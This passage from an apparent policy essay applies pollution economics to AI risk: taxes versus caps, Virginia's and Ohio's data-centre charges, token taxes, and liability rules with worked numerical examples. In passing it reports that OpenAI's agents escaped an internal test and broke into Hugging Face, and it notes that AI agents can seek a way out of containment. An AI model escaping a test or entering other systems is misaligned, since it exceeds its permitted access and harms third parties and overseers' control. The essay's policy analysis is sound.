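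A government that taxes smoke can start with a guess, measure the air and correct the rate. It can't correct its policy after extinction, so remedies that act before a dangerous system exists have an advantage over those that depend on learning from the damage. Most AI harms don't have this problem. Break-ins, fraud and false information leave victims who can report them, and a government could adjust a charge or a rule as the reports came in. Climate change falls in between, because some of its damage is permanent but much of it can be measured as it occurs. Faivre and Cen accept the likeness between catastrophic and environmental risk only "in some narrow ways", the main one being that both can do irreversible harm.

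### Disagreement about whether the danger exists

People who lived beside a factory could see the soot, but informed people disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, sometimes within one company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a summit in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out." At Meta, Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, opposed such warnings more strongly than the leaders of any other large developer.

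A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited in the Australian Treasury lecture, used three wordings to ask about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These answers show that the worry extends beyond a fringe, but they are much weaker evidence of the true probability, because building AI systems gives researchers no practice in forecasting extinction.

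People who agree on the odds of extinction could still disagree about whether to accept the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much extinction risk a well-meaning planner would accept in return for faster growth. The planner accepts very little, however fast the growth, if extra consumption quickly loses its value as people get richer, but far more if it loses value slowly. Jones's earlier work adds that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer might therefore accept a danger that someone expecting only better software would refuse.

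Such disagreement can be expensive, as the numerical example in the first section shows. Each unit there cost 20 to make and did 30 of harm. Suppose instead that half the experts think the harm is 0, the other half think it is 60, and the government considers both equally likely to be right. Its best tax is still the average, 30, and companies sell 50 units. But they should have sold 80 if the harm is 0, and 20 if it is 60. Society loses 450 in either case, so finding out who is right would be worth 450, the same amount the tax gained when everyone knew the harm was 30.

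Evidence is therefore valuable in its own right, provided the harm doesn't arrive while people are gathering it. Disagreement is also a reason to prefer measures that are useful on either view. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction can still want a developer to secure its systems, because security also prevents ordinary theft and break-ins.

Polluters usually had a motive to play down the harm they did. AI developers' motives are more complicated, because a warning that a model is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Faivre and Cen note that developers can benefit from such claims. A company's warnings and reassurances both deserve little weight without evidence that outsiders can check.

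### Harms that may not have a price

A company may simply pay a tax on the harm it causes and continue causing it. That is often the right result for smoke, but it is harder to accept when a company exposes a patient's medical records. The patient might have agreed to share them for money, but the company can pay a tax to the government without asking her. Laws that require her consent, or let her sue to stop the use, protect her choice as well as her finances.

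AI risk is more like pollution than it first appears. Smoke kills people who never agreed to breathe it, yet governments allow some smoke because banning all of it would cost too much. Calling a harm a wrong suggests that the victim's consent matters and that a company shouldn't be able to override a refusal by paying, but it doesn't settle how much a society should give up to prevent the harm.

Concentrated power is a stronger exception to the comparison with pollution. The Australian Treasury lecture warns that a company or government with far superior AI could gain an advantage so large that competition, elections and diplomacy no longer restrained it. A tax works only if the government can make the taxpayer pay. A reader's comment on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* raises the same difficulty for private bargaining, because an AI takeover could remove the governments that enforce property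 rights. Limits on how much power anyone can acquire would have to apply before anyone gained such an advantage. Forecasts of that advantage are speculative, but taxes and bargaining both depend on a working state, so they can't be the only protection against losing it.

### Better comparisons for particular harms

The danger of many institutions relying on one model is more like the danger of bank failures than that of smoke. A bank that takes too much risk can bring down others that lent to it, and none of them pays for the damage to the wider economy. Regulators make banks hold capital to absorb losses. A hospital or a payment company would instead need a second system it can switch to, since money in reserve won't keep a service running. The comparison is imperfect because bank failures spread from one bank to the next, which may leave time to intervene, while a fault in a shared model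 can stop all its users at once.

The best comparison for accidents during testing is a leak from a laboratory that studies dangerous germs. The laboratory does the research to learn something useful, and the harm comes from a failure of containment rather than from anything it sells, so a tax on its output would not address the danger. The obvious remedies are secure premises, strict procedures and prompt reporting of leaks. Unlike germs, AI agents can look for a way out, so a barrier that worked in earlier tests may later fail.

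Overfishing resembles the race between AI developers, because skippers harm themselves as well as one another, and a common limit could leave them all better off. But officials can weigh a catch and divide a quota between boats, whereas progress in AI is harder to measure and its rewards, which go mainly to the winner, are harder to share. Another difference is that a damaged fish stock may recover once fishing stops.

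### Is the market itself a misaligned optimiser?

Some writers reverse the comparison and liken the market to a badly designed AI that pursues profit as a poor substitute for human welfare. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that the imagined AI that destroys the world to grow more strawberries behaves much like a company with no goal but growth. The novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI" in a talk the same month. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander described competition as making people sacrifice anything they value that doesn't help them win, even when they all hate the result. This version of the comparison covers a problem that the smoke example leaves out, which is that companies still chase profit after a tax corrects one harm. They may shift to another harm that nobody has measured, or lobby to weaken the tax, so a government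 has to keep looking for the next gap. The comparison goes too far when it treats profit as unrelated to welfare. A baker usually profits by making bread that people want, and in the first section's example even the untaxed market left society 800 better off than a ban. A market also has no single goal or plan, and governments have often changed its rules without having to outwit it. The comparison explains why unpriced harms keep appearing, but it applies to bread as much as to AI, so it can't show that AI is especially dangerous.

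## Would taxes or tradable permits work for AI as they did for pollution?

Governments have sometimes reduced a harm cheaply by putting a price on it. Two American permit markets, one for sulphur dioxide and one for lead in petrol, are among the best-documented successes. Officials could measure both substances much more easily than they could measure most AI risks.

### Sulphur dioxide

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Until 1990, American regulators usually told each class of polluter how much it could emit or what equipment to install. The Clean Air Act Amendments of that year limited power stations' total emissions instead. The government gave the stations allowances, each a permit to emit one ton. Stations could save spare allowances or sell them to others that wanted to emit more, and a station was fined $2,000 for each ton it emitted without an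 allowance.

Trading saves money because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. For example, one plant might be able to cut its emissions for $200 a ton and another for $800. If a rule makes each of them cut 10 tons, the total cost is $10,000. If they can trade, the same 20-ton cut costs $4,000, because the first plant makes all of it and sells 10 allowances to the second for between $200 and $800 each.

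*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power plants' SO2 emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons a year, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. By 2010 emissions were 5.1 million tons, far below the cap of 8.95 million. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and nearly every plant complied. Estimates of the cost savings range from 15% to 90%, depending on the period and on which traditional regulation researchers compare with trading.

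The programme cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year and brought benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion, but hardly any of those benefits were the ones Congress had wanted. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists expected. More than 95% of the gain came from people breathing fewer fine particles, a danger that researchers understood properly only after the law had passed. Congress had no credible estimate of the benefits when it chose the cap, and set it roughly at the point where further cuts would become much more expensive. A government can therefore set a useful limit before it can measure the harm, though Congress was also lucky in this case.

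Luck also helped keep down the costs of the sulphur dioxide market. Earlier deregulation of the railways had made it cheap to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power stations, and many plants cut their emissions by switching fuel. Court decisions and the new regulations that followed them later led to the market's collapse.

Acid rain was largely a side effect of earlier rules. In the 1970s, the government limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide near the ground, so utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys. The air around the plants improved, but the acid fell tens or hundreds of miles downwind. A tax on AI could fail in the same way if it applied to something companies can change without reducing the harm.

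### Lead and traffic

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to improve engine performance. Lead harms children's mental development and raises adults' blood pressure. By the early 1980s, the lead content of American petrol had fallen by about 80%, partly because newer cars needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986.

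From late 1982, refineries could meet the limit jointly. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. A refinery that makes 100 million gallons with 0.7 grams in each has used 40 million grams less than it could have. It can sell credits for that amount to a refinery that makes 40 million gallons with 2.1 grams in each, and the average for the two is 1.1. From 1985, refineries could also save unused credits for the stricter years ahead. Unlike the sulphur dioxide programme, this one did not cap total lead, so the total would have risen if refineries had made more leaded petrol with the same average lead content.

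EPA (1985) forecast that a tighter limit on lead in gasoline would spare 172,000 children from ill effects in 1986 alone. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that trading and saving credits cut the cost of the phasedown by hundreds of millions of dollars. But the flexibility probably led to more violations, and officials had to do more checking than they expected.

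Most refiners at first wanted the government to withdraw the limits. Several large ones changed their minds after investing in new equipment, because the limits then hurt their smaller rivals more. AI developers that have already paid for strong safeguards may come to support regulation for the same reason. Their support would help a law pass, but it wouldn't show that the law was good.

A charge can also work when officials set it by political compromise. New York planned to charge most cars $15 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at peak times, but the governor reduced this to $9 before the scheme began in January 2025. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs it, has reported that about 10% fewer vehicles enter the zone. Cameras can count the cars, and a driver who works in Manhattan can't avoid the charge by moving the trip to another state.

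### When a cap is safer than a tax

If a government knew every cost, it could reach the same result with a tax or a cap. In the first section's example, a tax of 30 and a cap of 50 units both lead to 50 units. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the choice between them matters when the government doesn't know how much it will cost companies to cut back.

Suppose factories save money by discharging waste into a lake instead of treating it. Treatment may be cheap or expensive, and the government considers both equally likely. If it is cheap, the first ton that the factories discharge saves them 60, the next saves 59, and so on down to zero. If it is expensive, the savings start at 100. With a tax of 30 a ton, the factories discharge 30 tons in the first case and 70 in the second. With a cap of 50 tons, they discharge 50 in both. The table shows how much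 society loses compared with the best possible amount of discharge.

| Harm from the waste | Loss under the tax (cheap / expensive treatment) | Loss under the cap (cheap / expensive treatment) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 for every ton | 0 / 0 | 200 / 200 |
| None up to 50 tons, then 100 for each further ton | 400 / 1,200 | 0 / 0 |

When every ton does the same harm, the tax is better because it lets the factories discharge more when treatment is expensive. But the cap is better when the lake can absorb only 50 tons. Even the best tax, which is 50, then loses 600 on average because it makes the factories treat far too much waste if treatment is cheap.

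Where costs and harms rise in straight lines, Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how fast the cost of cutting rises with each further ton, b is how fast the harm per ton rises, and σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost. In the table's first row, σ is 20, c is 1 and b is 0, so the advantage is 200. If b is greater than c, the advantage is negative and the cap is better.

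Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favour a tax or a cap, provided it is unrelated to the cost of cutting back. In the previous section's example, where the harm was either 0 or 60 per unit, a cap of 50 units would have lost the same 450 as the tax of 30. People who say that a cap is safer because nobody knows how dangerous AI is therefore also need to argue that the danger rises steeply past some point. They need a rough idea of where that point is, too, since a cap of 50 tons wouldn't protect a lake that can absorb only 30.

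### Which AI harms rise steeply?

Carbon emissions from data centres suit a tax. Climate damage depends on the world's total emissions over many years, so each ton a data centre emits does about the same harm.

The harm from data centres' demand for water and power rises sharply near the limit of local supply. A data centre that draws on a half-empty reservoir in a drought may cause little trouble until the pipes lose pressure, after which each extra litre harms its neighbours a lot. The same is true of a power grid on the hottest afternoon of the year. A limit on what data centres can draw at such times is safer than a charge, which officials might set too low.

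Fraud, false information and leaks of private data probably grow roughly in line with how much people use AI. A tax would therefore suit these harms, but nobody can measure them well enough to set the rate. The danger of many institutions depending on one model is small while most have alternatives, but it rises quickly as the last alternatives disappear. This suggests a limit on how many essential services can share a supplier.

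A cap suits catastrophic risk better than a tax does if a model becomes dangerous when it gains a particular ability. But letting companies trade permits could make this risk worse. Suppose a government caps the computing power for training new models at 100 units and gives each of five companies a permit for 20. If a dangerous model needs 60 units, no company can train one alone. If the companies can trade, one of them can buy 40 units from the others and train the model, and the total still stays within the cap.

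Critics of sulphur dioxide trading had a milder version of this worry, fearing that it would concentrate pollution in a few places. Schmalensee and Stavins report that no serious hot spots developed, though later research suggested that the market would have done better if permits had reflected where each ton did its damage. With AI, a single model could account for most of the danger. A safe cap would have to apply to each model separately and forbid trading, so it would be a safety rule rather than a market.

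Faivre and Cen similarly distinguish harms that grow with use from harms that nobody can undo. They think a charge near the customer can suit the first kind, such as demand for electricity. For the second kind, such as the release of a powerful model without safeguards, they would intervene earlier, at the development stage.

### What could a government tax?

A tax can only discourage what it is charged on. A good base for an AI tax would track the harm, be easy to measure and be hard to move abroad. None of the four main candidates meets all three conditions.

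| Tax base | What it tracks | Can officials measure it? | Can companies avoid it by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Strain on the grid and, roughly, emissions | Yes, with meters | Yes, by building data centres elsewhere |
| Computing power | Roughly, how large and capable models are | Fairly well in large data centres | Yes, by training abroad |
| Tokens | How much customers use AI | Not yet reliably | Not easily, if the tax depends on where the user is |
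| Revenue or profit | How much companies gain | Yes, though AI's share is often unclear | Profits can move easily, sales less so |

Defining AI is a problem for any tax that applies only to AI. If a government taxes all training, a hospital that adapts an existing model to its own records might owe tax, and might use a less suitable model to avoid it. Faivre and Cen suggest relying on companies' own advertising, so that a firm that sells itself as an AI business pays tax on all its data centres. This would also discourage firms from exaggerating how much AI they use, though a large company could move its AI work to a separate firm that doesn't advertise itself as an AI business.

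### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia has avoided the definition problem by taxing data centres of every kind. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use between July 2026 and June 2028. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year owes about $9.6 million. The tax also covers electricity that a data centre generates for itself, so an operator can't escape it by installing its own gas turbines.

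The tax is easy to collect but only loosely matches the harm. The rate is the same for solar power on a mild day as for gas power during a shortage, so an operator pays no less tax by switching to cleaner power or moving use away from busy times. The revenue goes into the state's general fund, and the law doesn't direct any of it to households whose bills have risen.

The tax also weakens as data centres grow. Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds nearly all the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. The tax reaches that limit when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. If they used twice as much, the average rate after refunds would be about 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rate of a tax meant to discourage harm would stay the same or rise as the grid came under more strain.

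Wingfield (2026) explains in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* that Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. The state therefore taxes the electricity that servers use while giving their owners a tax break for buying them. The new tax looks more like a way to raise up to $1.2 billion over two years than an attempt to price a particular harm.

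Virginia Democrats have reached a deal to tax data centers. Technology companies used to defend their tax breaks by threatening to build elsewhere, but E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that this threat became less convincing as other states considered their own restrictions. Companies could still move to other countries, and Faivre and Cen warn that they may train and run their models wherever taxes are lower unless governments coordinate.

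### Ohio's charge for reserved power

Ohio's charge targets a narrower problem. When a data centre needs less electricity than forecast, other customers may have to pay for the unused power lines. In July 2025, the state's utilities commission ordered AEP Ohio to set separate terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025). According to Power Magazine, the 85% minimum on reserved capacity mentioned in the second section applies for up to 12 years to new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts.

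AEP Ohio's previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 would have paid for 65 under the old terms and now pays for 85, so the capacity that other customers might have to cover falls from 35 megawatts to 15. Developers also pay AEP Ohio up to $100,000 for a study of each request, and those with weak credit must put up more collateral.

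New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that more than 30 gigawatts of proposed projects shrank to 5.6 gigawatts of signed agreements by February 2026. Some of the missing projects may have moved to other states, and others were probably never serious, so data centres won't necessarily use 25 gigawatts less electricity. In either case, AEP Ohio no longer has to plan for these projects, which is the main benefit of the charge.

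Manufacturers have challenged the charge in the Ohio Supreme Court. They argue that AEP Ohio gave regulators no concrete evidence for its demand forecast and should not be able to single out one industry, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) adds that the association's expert witness thought the terms could cost customers several billion dollars. The association represents heavy users of electricity, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the collapse in requests supports its complaint that the forecasts were inflated. The collapse also suggests that the charge was a good way to expose inflated forecasts.

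Ohio's charge comes closer than Virginia's tax to making companies bear a cost they cause. It applies to reserving capacity, the decision that creates the cost. Utilities already know roughly what that capacity costs, while the costs of most other AI harms are less clear.

### Taxing computation and tokens

A tax on computing power would cover both the training and use of AI models. Cloud companies already record how much computation their customers use and whether it is for training. Faivre and Cen point out that taxing purchases of computing time would encourage the largest developers to build their own data centres, so the tax would have to cover internal use too.

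A tax on computing power would reward efficiency. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a company that halves its tax by finding a way to produce the same computer code with half the computation. The lower tax makes sense if the aim is to save electricity, but not if the aim is to reduce dangerous abilities, because the more efficient model is no safer. As the previous section explained, the tax would also charge the company that first reaches a dangerous ability too little and its followers too much.

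Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens instead. The developer would add a percentage of the price to the customer's bill, such as 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so a developer couldn't avoid the tax by moving its servers. Countries with no large AI developers would also receive some revenue.

One difficulty is counting the tokens. A developer could split the same text into fewer tokens when it reports to the tax office, or leave out the hidden ones that a model produces while working out an answer. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the numbers. The next option would be a standard charge for each type of model, and the last resort would be to inspect the model's internal workings. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps. There is also no good way to tax a company that downloads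 a free model and runs it on its own computers. The United States might also retaliate against countries that tax its AI companies, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services.

Even an accurate token count would be a poor measure of harm. A student may use a million tokens harmlessly, while a criminal may need only a few thousand to plan an attack. Irwin and colleagues' proposal is better suited to raising money than to correcting an externality. They mainly want to replace the revenue that governments lose when AI takes over people's work, and they would exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, to avoid discouraging investment. An employer that replaced its staff with AI could therefore still save payroll tax, and the second section's example of a wasteful replacement would remain profitable.

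### Taxing revenue and profit

A tax on profit usually doesn't change a company's choices. If a rushed release would earn 100 and a careful one 90, a 20% tax reduces these to 80 and 72, so rushing still pays more. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to raise money from the companies that gain most from large models, but they accept that this wouldn't price any particular harm.

A heavy enough tax might still slow a race for a huge prize, because it would reduce the winner's gain but not the harm a catastrophe would do to the people who run the company. In the third section's example, a second company joined the race for a prize of 10 even though its entry raised the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 45%, because it expected −10.75 from joining and −12 from staying out. If a tax took half of the prize, joining would be worth about −12.1, and the company would stay out. The tax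 would also have to apply to rivals in other countries, and it would take just as much from a company that had earned the prize safely.

Revenue from any of these taxes could pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that the American standards agency, NIST, received at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 budget, of which its centre for AI standards could get up to $10 million. Virginia's tax could raise more than ten times that $55 million in a year. The Senate can also pass some tax laws with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes. A modest tax that didn't change companies' behaviour could still be worthwhile, but only if the law reserved the money for inspectors. AI companies would probably lobby for exemptions, and the workers and communities who would benefit from the tax would find it harder to organise.

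### Different taxes for different industries

Acemoglu and Lensman study the spread of AI through the economy instead of its development. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Only some industries could then switch back to the old one.

Waiting is useful because society learns from the passing of time. In their example, the initial chance that the technology will cause a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. An industry should switch once

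yearly gain > μ × λ × η × K

where μ is the current chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back, and K is its lasting loss if it couldn't. The safest industries should go first, and the rest should follow as μ falls.

The best pace for adopting a new technology can be very slow. Suppose a disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries couldn't switch back. If the technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach every industry. By the paper's formula, no industry should switch in the first 18 years, and fewer than a third should have switched by year 30.

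If growth rises to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that a delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This second reason depends heavily on the growth and discount rates. Future benefits grow at 3.8% a year and the model discounts them at 4%, so benefits a century away count almost as much as those today. A delay could still harm patients who need a new drug this decade.

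Companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a yearly tax on each industry that uses the technology:

tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g)

Here δ is the damage to society and γ the part the company bears, both as multiples of the technology's output Q. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, adds up the harm over all the years the industry would be stuck. In their example, the tax eventually falls towards zero if no disaster comes, because confidence in the technology grows faster than the damage it could do.

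A single tax rate for every industry often can't stop harmful uses of AI while allowing beneficial ones. Suppose adopting AI would earn 10 a year for social media companies and 10 for delivery companies. The expected harm is 30 in social media, of which the companies bear 2, and 6 in delivery, of which the companies bear 5. After their own losses, social media companies would gain 8 and delivery companies 5, so social media companies have the stronger motive to adopt AI. But society would lose 20 if they did, and gain 4 if delivery companies did. A uniform tax above 8 would stop both industries. A tax between 5 and 8 would stop only the delivery companies, which is the worst result. Separate taxes of 28 on social media and 1 on delivery, equal to the harm each imposes on others, would stop social media companies and let delivery companies go ahead.

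But officials are unlikely to know that the right numbers are 28 and 1. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a temporary ban in the industries that could do the most damage, while the others choose freely. In the example, officials would need to know only that social media was the more dangerous of the two. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a well-chosen ban improves on an unregulated market, and that combining it with a uniform tax generally works better than using either alone. A ban also avoids the need for a price that everyone accepts. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles argue that a tax can fail when companies and the government hold different beliefs about the harm.

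The case for delay is weaker if people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it. In the model, society learns at the same rate whether every industry adopts the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, in which case a few industries should try it first. They also acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. The model leaves out harm that occurs before any industry adopts the technology. A ban on AI in social media would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke in during a test.

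## Would liability and compulsory insurance make developers bear the risk?

Hugging Face's natural remedy would be to sue OpenAI for what the break-in cost it. Courts set the payment after the harm, so officials don't have to estimate the harm in advance, as they would to set a tax. A company that expects to pay can use what it knows about its own systems to prevent the damage.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability is better suited to AI than a tax is, and contrasts AI with climate change. Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax on emissions makes more sense than lawsuits. AI risk is harder to tax, for the reasons already given, but once a harm has happened, people may well be able to trace it to one system and its developer.

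### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. American law already applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

Negligence and strict liability can lead to different decisions. Suppose a developer wants to run a test that has a 10% chance of doing $20 million of damage to other companies. For $500,000 it can isolate the test, which cuts the chance to 1%. This saves others an expected $1.8 million, so a court would probably call it careless not to isolate the test, and the developer will do so under either rule. But an expected $200,000 of harm remains, and under negligence the developer doesn't have to pay for it. If the test is worth $600,000 to the developer, it gains $100,000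 by going ahead, while the developer and the other companies together lose an expected $100,000. Under strict liability it would cancel the test.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts applying negligence law to overlook whether a developer should have released a model at all. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether his trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a developer that runs all the usual tests might escape liability for releasing a model that was too dangerous to release.

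Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagrees. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that courts can find a company negligent for doing something that nobody could do safely enough. Courts seldom question the decision to drive because society accepts the risks of ordinary driving, but it has not accepted the risks of releasing an AI system that may behave dangerously. Courts have decided so few cases about general-purpose AI that either view could prove right.

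Strict liability has a clearer advantage where nobody yet knows how to prevent a harm. A negligence rule mainly encourages companies to adopt established precautions. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm even if it took those precautions, so it also has a reason to invent better ones.

### What the courts have decided so far

Negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. If courts decided that AI models were products, developers could also face product liability, which is partly strict. However, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

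Most of the first cases concern people whom chatbots allegedly encouraged to harm themselves or others. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, so it won't produce a verdict for other courts to follow. Families have filed similar claims against OpenAI. EconoFact (2026) describes AI lawsuits as growing in number and variety.

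Lawsuits can bring out information even before they are decided. The complaint over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, it is much more direct evidence of racing than the reports of shorter testing described earlier. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability would give victims less reason to look for such evidence, because they could win without showing that the company was careless.

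California has passed one law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The European Union has gone further by revising its product liability rules to cover software, including AI. Member states have until December 2026 to put those rules into national law.

Hugging Face might have a weak case under these American rules. Product liability covers products that a company sells or distributes, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigating and protecting itself. He concludes that tort law, which covers injuries outside contracts, currently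 offers no compensation for that spending. He proposes that courts give developers a duty to prevent their models from doing anything that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it.

### How much should a developer pay?

Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes can make it too cautious, because customers also gain from its product. Choi and colleagues also work out the right liability for a developer with no competitors. A safe system earns the developer 1 and gives customers a consumer surplus of C. An unsafe system does harm D, of which the developer pays L. If λ is the chance that the system is unsafe, releasing it is profitable when

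(1 − λ) × 1 > λ × L, which means λ < 1/(1 + L)

Release is good for everyone together when

(1 − λ) × (1 + C) > λ × D, which means λ < (1 + C)/(1 + C + D)

The two limits are equal when

L = D/(1 + C)

For example, if the harm is 99 and the consumer surplus is 2, the developer should pay 33. It then releases the system only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 34, or about 2.9%, which is also the best limit for society. If it had to pay the full 99, it would release the system only if the chance were below 1%, and customers would lose some systems that were worth the risk. If the law capped liability at 9, the developer would release the system at any risk below 10%. At a risk of 9%, the developer would expect to gain 0.1, while society as a whole would expect to lose about 6.2.

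The right liability is the same when the developer can test the system first. Suppose there are two equally valuable periods, and a test catches 80% of unsafe systems but delays release until the second. A developer that skips the test can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period. With liability of 33, the developer releases at once if the risk is below 3.6%, tests first if it is between 3.6% and 13.2%, and abandons the system if it is higher. If liability is capped at 9, the developer skips the test at any risk up to 12.2%.

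Paying 33 gives the developer the right incentive but compensates victims for only a third of their losses. The government could instead make the developer pay the full 99 and pay it 2 for each safe release, which produces the same limit of 2.9%. Weil prefers a combination like this, with full liability for harm and separate subsidies for the benefits.

Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies could be precise enough. A user might ask a model for code that is probably meant for a harmless purpose but could help an attacker. Under strict liability, the developer has a reason to make the model refuse, because the developer would pay for the damage from an attack and earn almost nothing extra from the harmless use. A general subsidy for AI development wouldn't change that, since the developer would receive it whether or not the model refused. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers to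 particular requests, which no government could realistically manage. Under a negligence rule, a court could consider the benefits of providing such code when deciding whether the developer acted reasonably.

This objection is persuasive for everyday abilities like writing code, but weaker for abilities few customers need, such as designing a new pathogen. A legislature could limit strict liability to abilities of that kind, though Ramakrishnan expects the boundary to be hard to draw. Finding flaws in software, for instance, helps both attackers and defenders.

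### When does liability work better than regulation?

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out the four standard considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the danger, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

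AI developers know far more about their systems than officials do, which is an argument for liability. But even developers poorly understand some of the worst dangers, and liability can discourage them from finding out more, because a study that reveals a danger may later help a victim prove that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying since society depends on these companies to discover what their models can do. He suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause.

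Victims of AI may often be unable to sue. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Harms such as election interference may give nobody a right to compensation. Developers can expect to pay for only part of such damage, so liability will deter them too little.

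Liability can cost little to administer when accidents are rare, because courts act only after someone sues. But a case can take years, and judges may struggle with technical evidence when many of the available experts have ties to the companies.

Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators have imperfect information and companies can escape some lawsuits or fail to pay the full damages. The case for liability is strong for everyday harms from AI, where the victim can identify the developer and the developer can pay. It is much weaker for catastrophes, mainly because no company could pay the damages.

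### Companies that can't pay

A company is judgment-proof when a court could award more than the company can pay. Such a company has too little reason to prevent a very large loss, because it can lose only what it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion of damage. The table uses his figures for the cost and effect of three sets of safety measures and adds the expected losses. Dollar amounts are in millions.

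| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected total cost under strict liability | Society's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but the company chooses the basic ones.

Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better near bankruptcy, because a company can avoid paying damages by taking enough care. If courts required the advanced measures, the company would adopt them, since spending $50 million to escape liability is better than an expected cost of $60 million. He also thinks negligence would encourage the comprehensive measures, but his figures don't support this. Even with no safety measures, the company expects to lose only $100 million, so it wouldn't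 spend $200 million to avoid liability. If courts required the comprehensive measures, it would adopt the basic ones and accept the risk of liability.

Liability can encourage recklessness when a company faces ruin. Imagine a developer with $20 billion that expects to owe $30 billion for an accident. Its owners will get nothing unless it earns more than $10 billion before the court rules. A hurried release that is equally likely to earn or lose $20 billion would earn nothing on average, but it gives the owners an even chance of keeping $10 billion. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer in this position might race faster.

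### Damages for near misses

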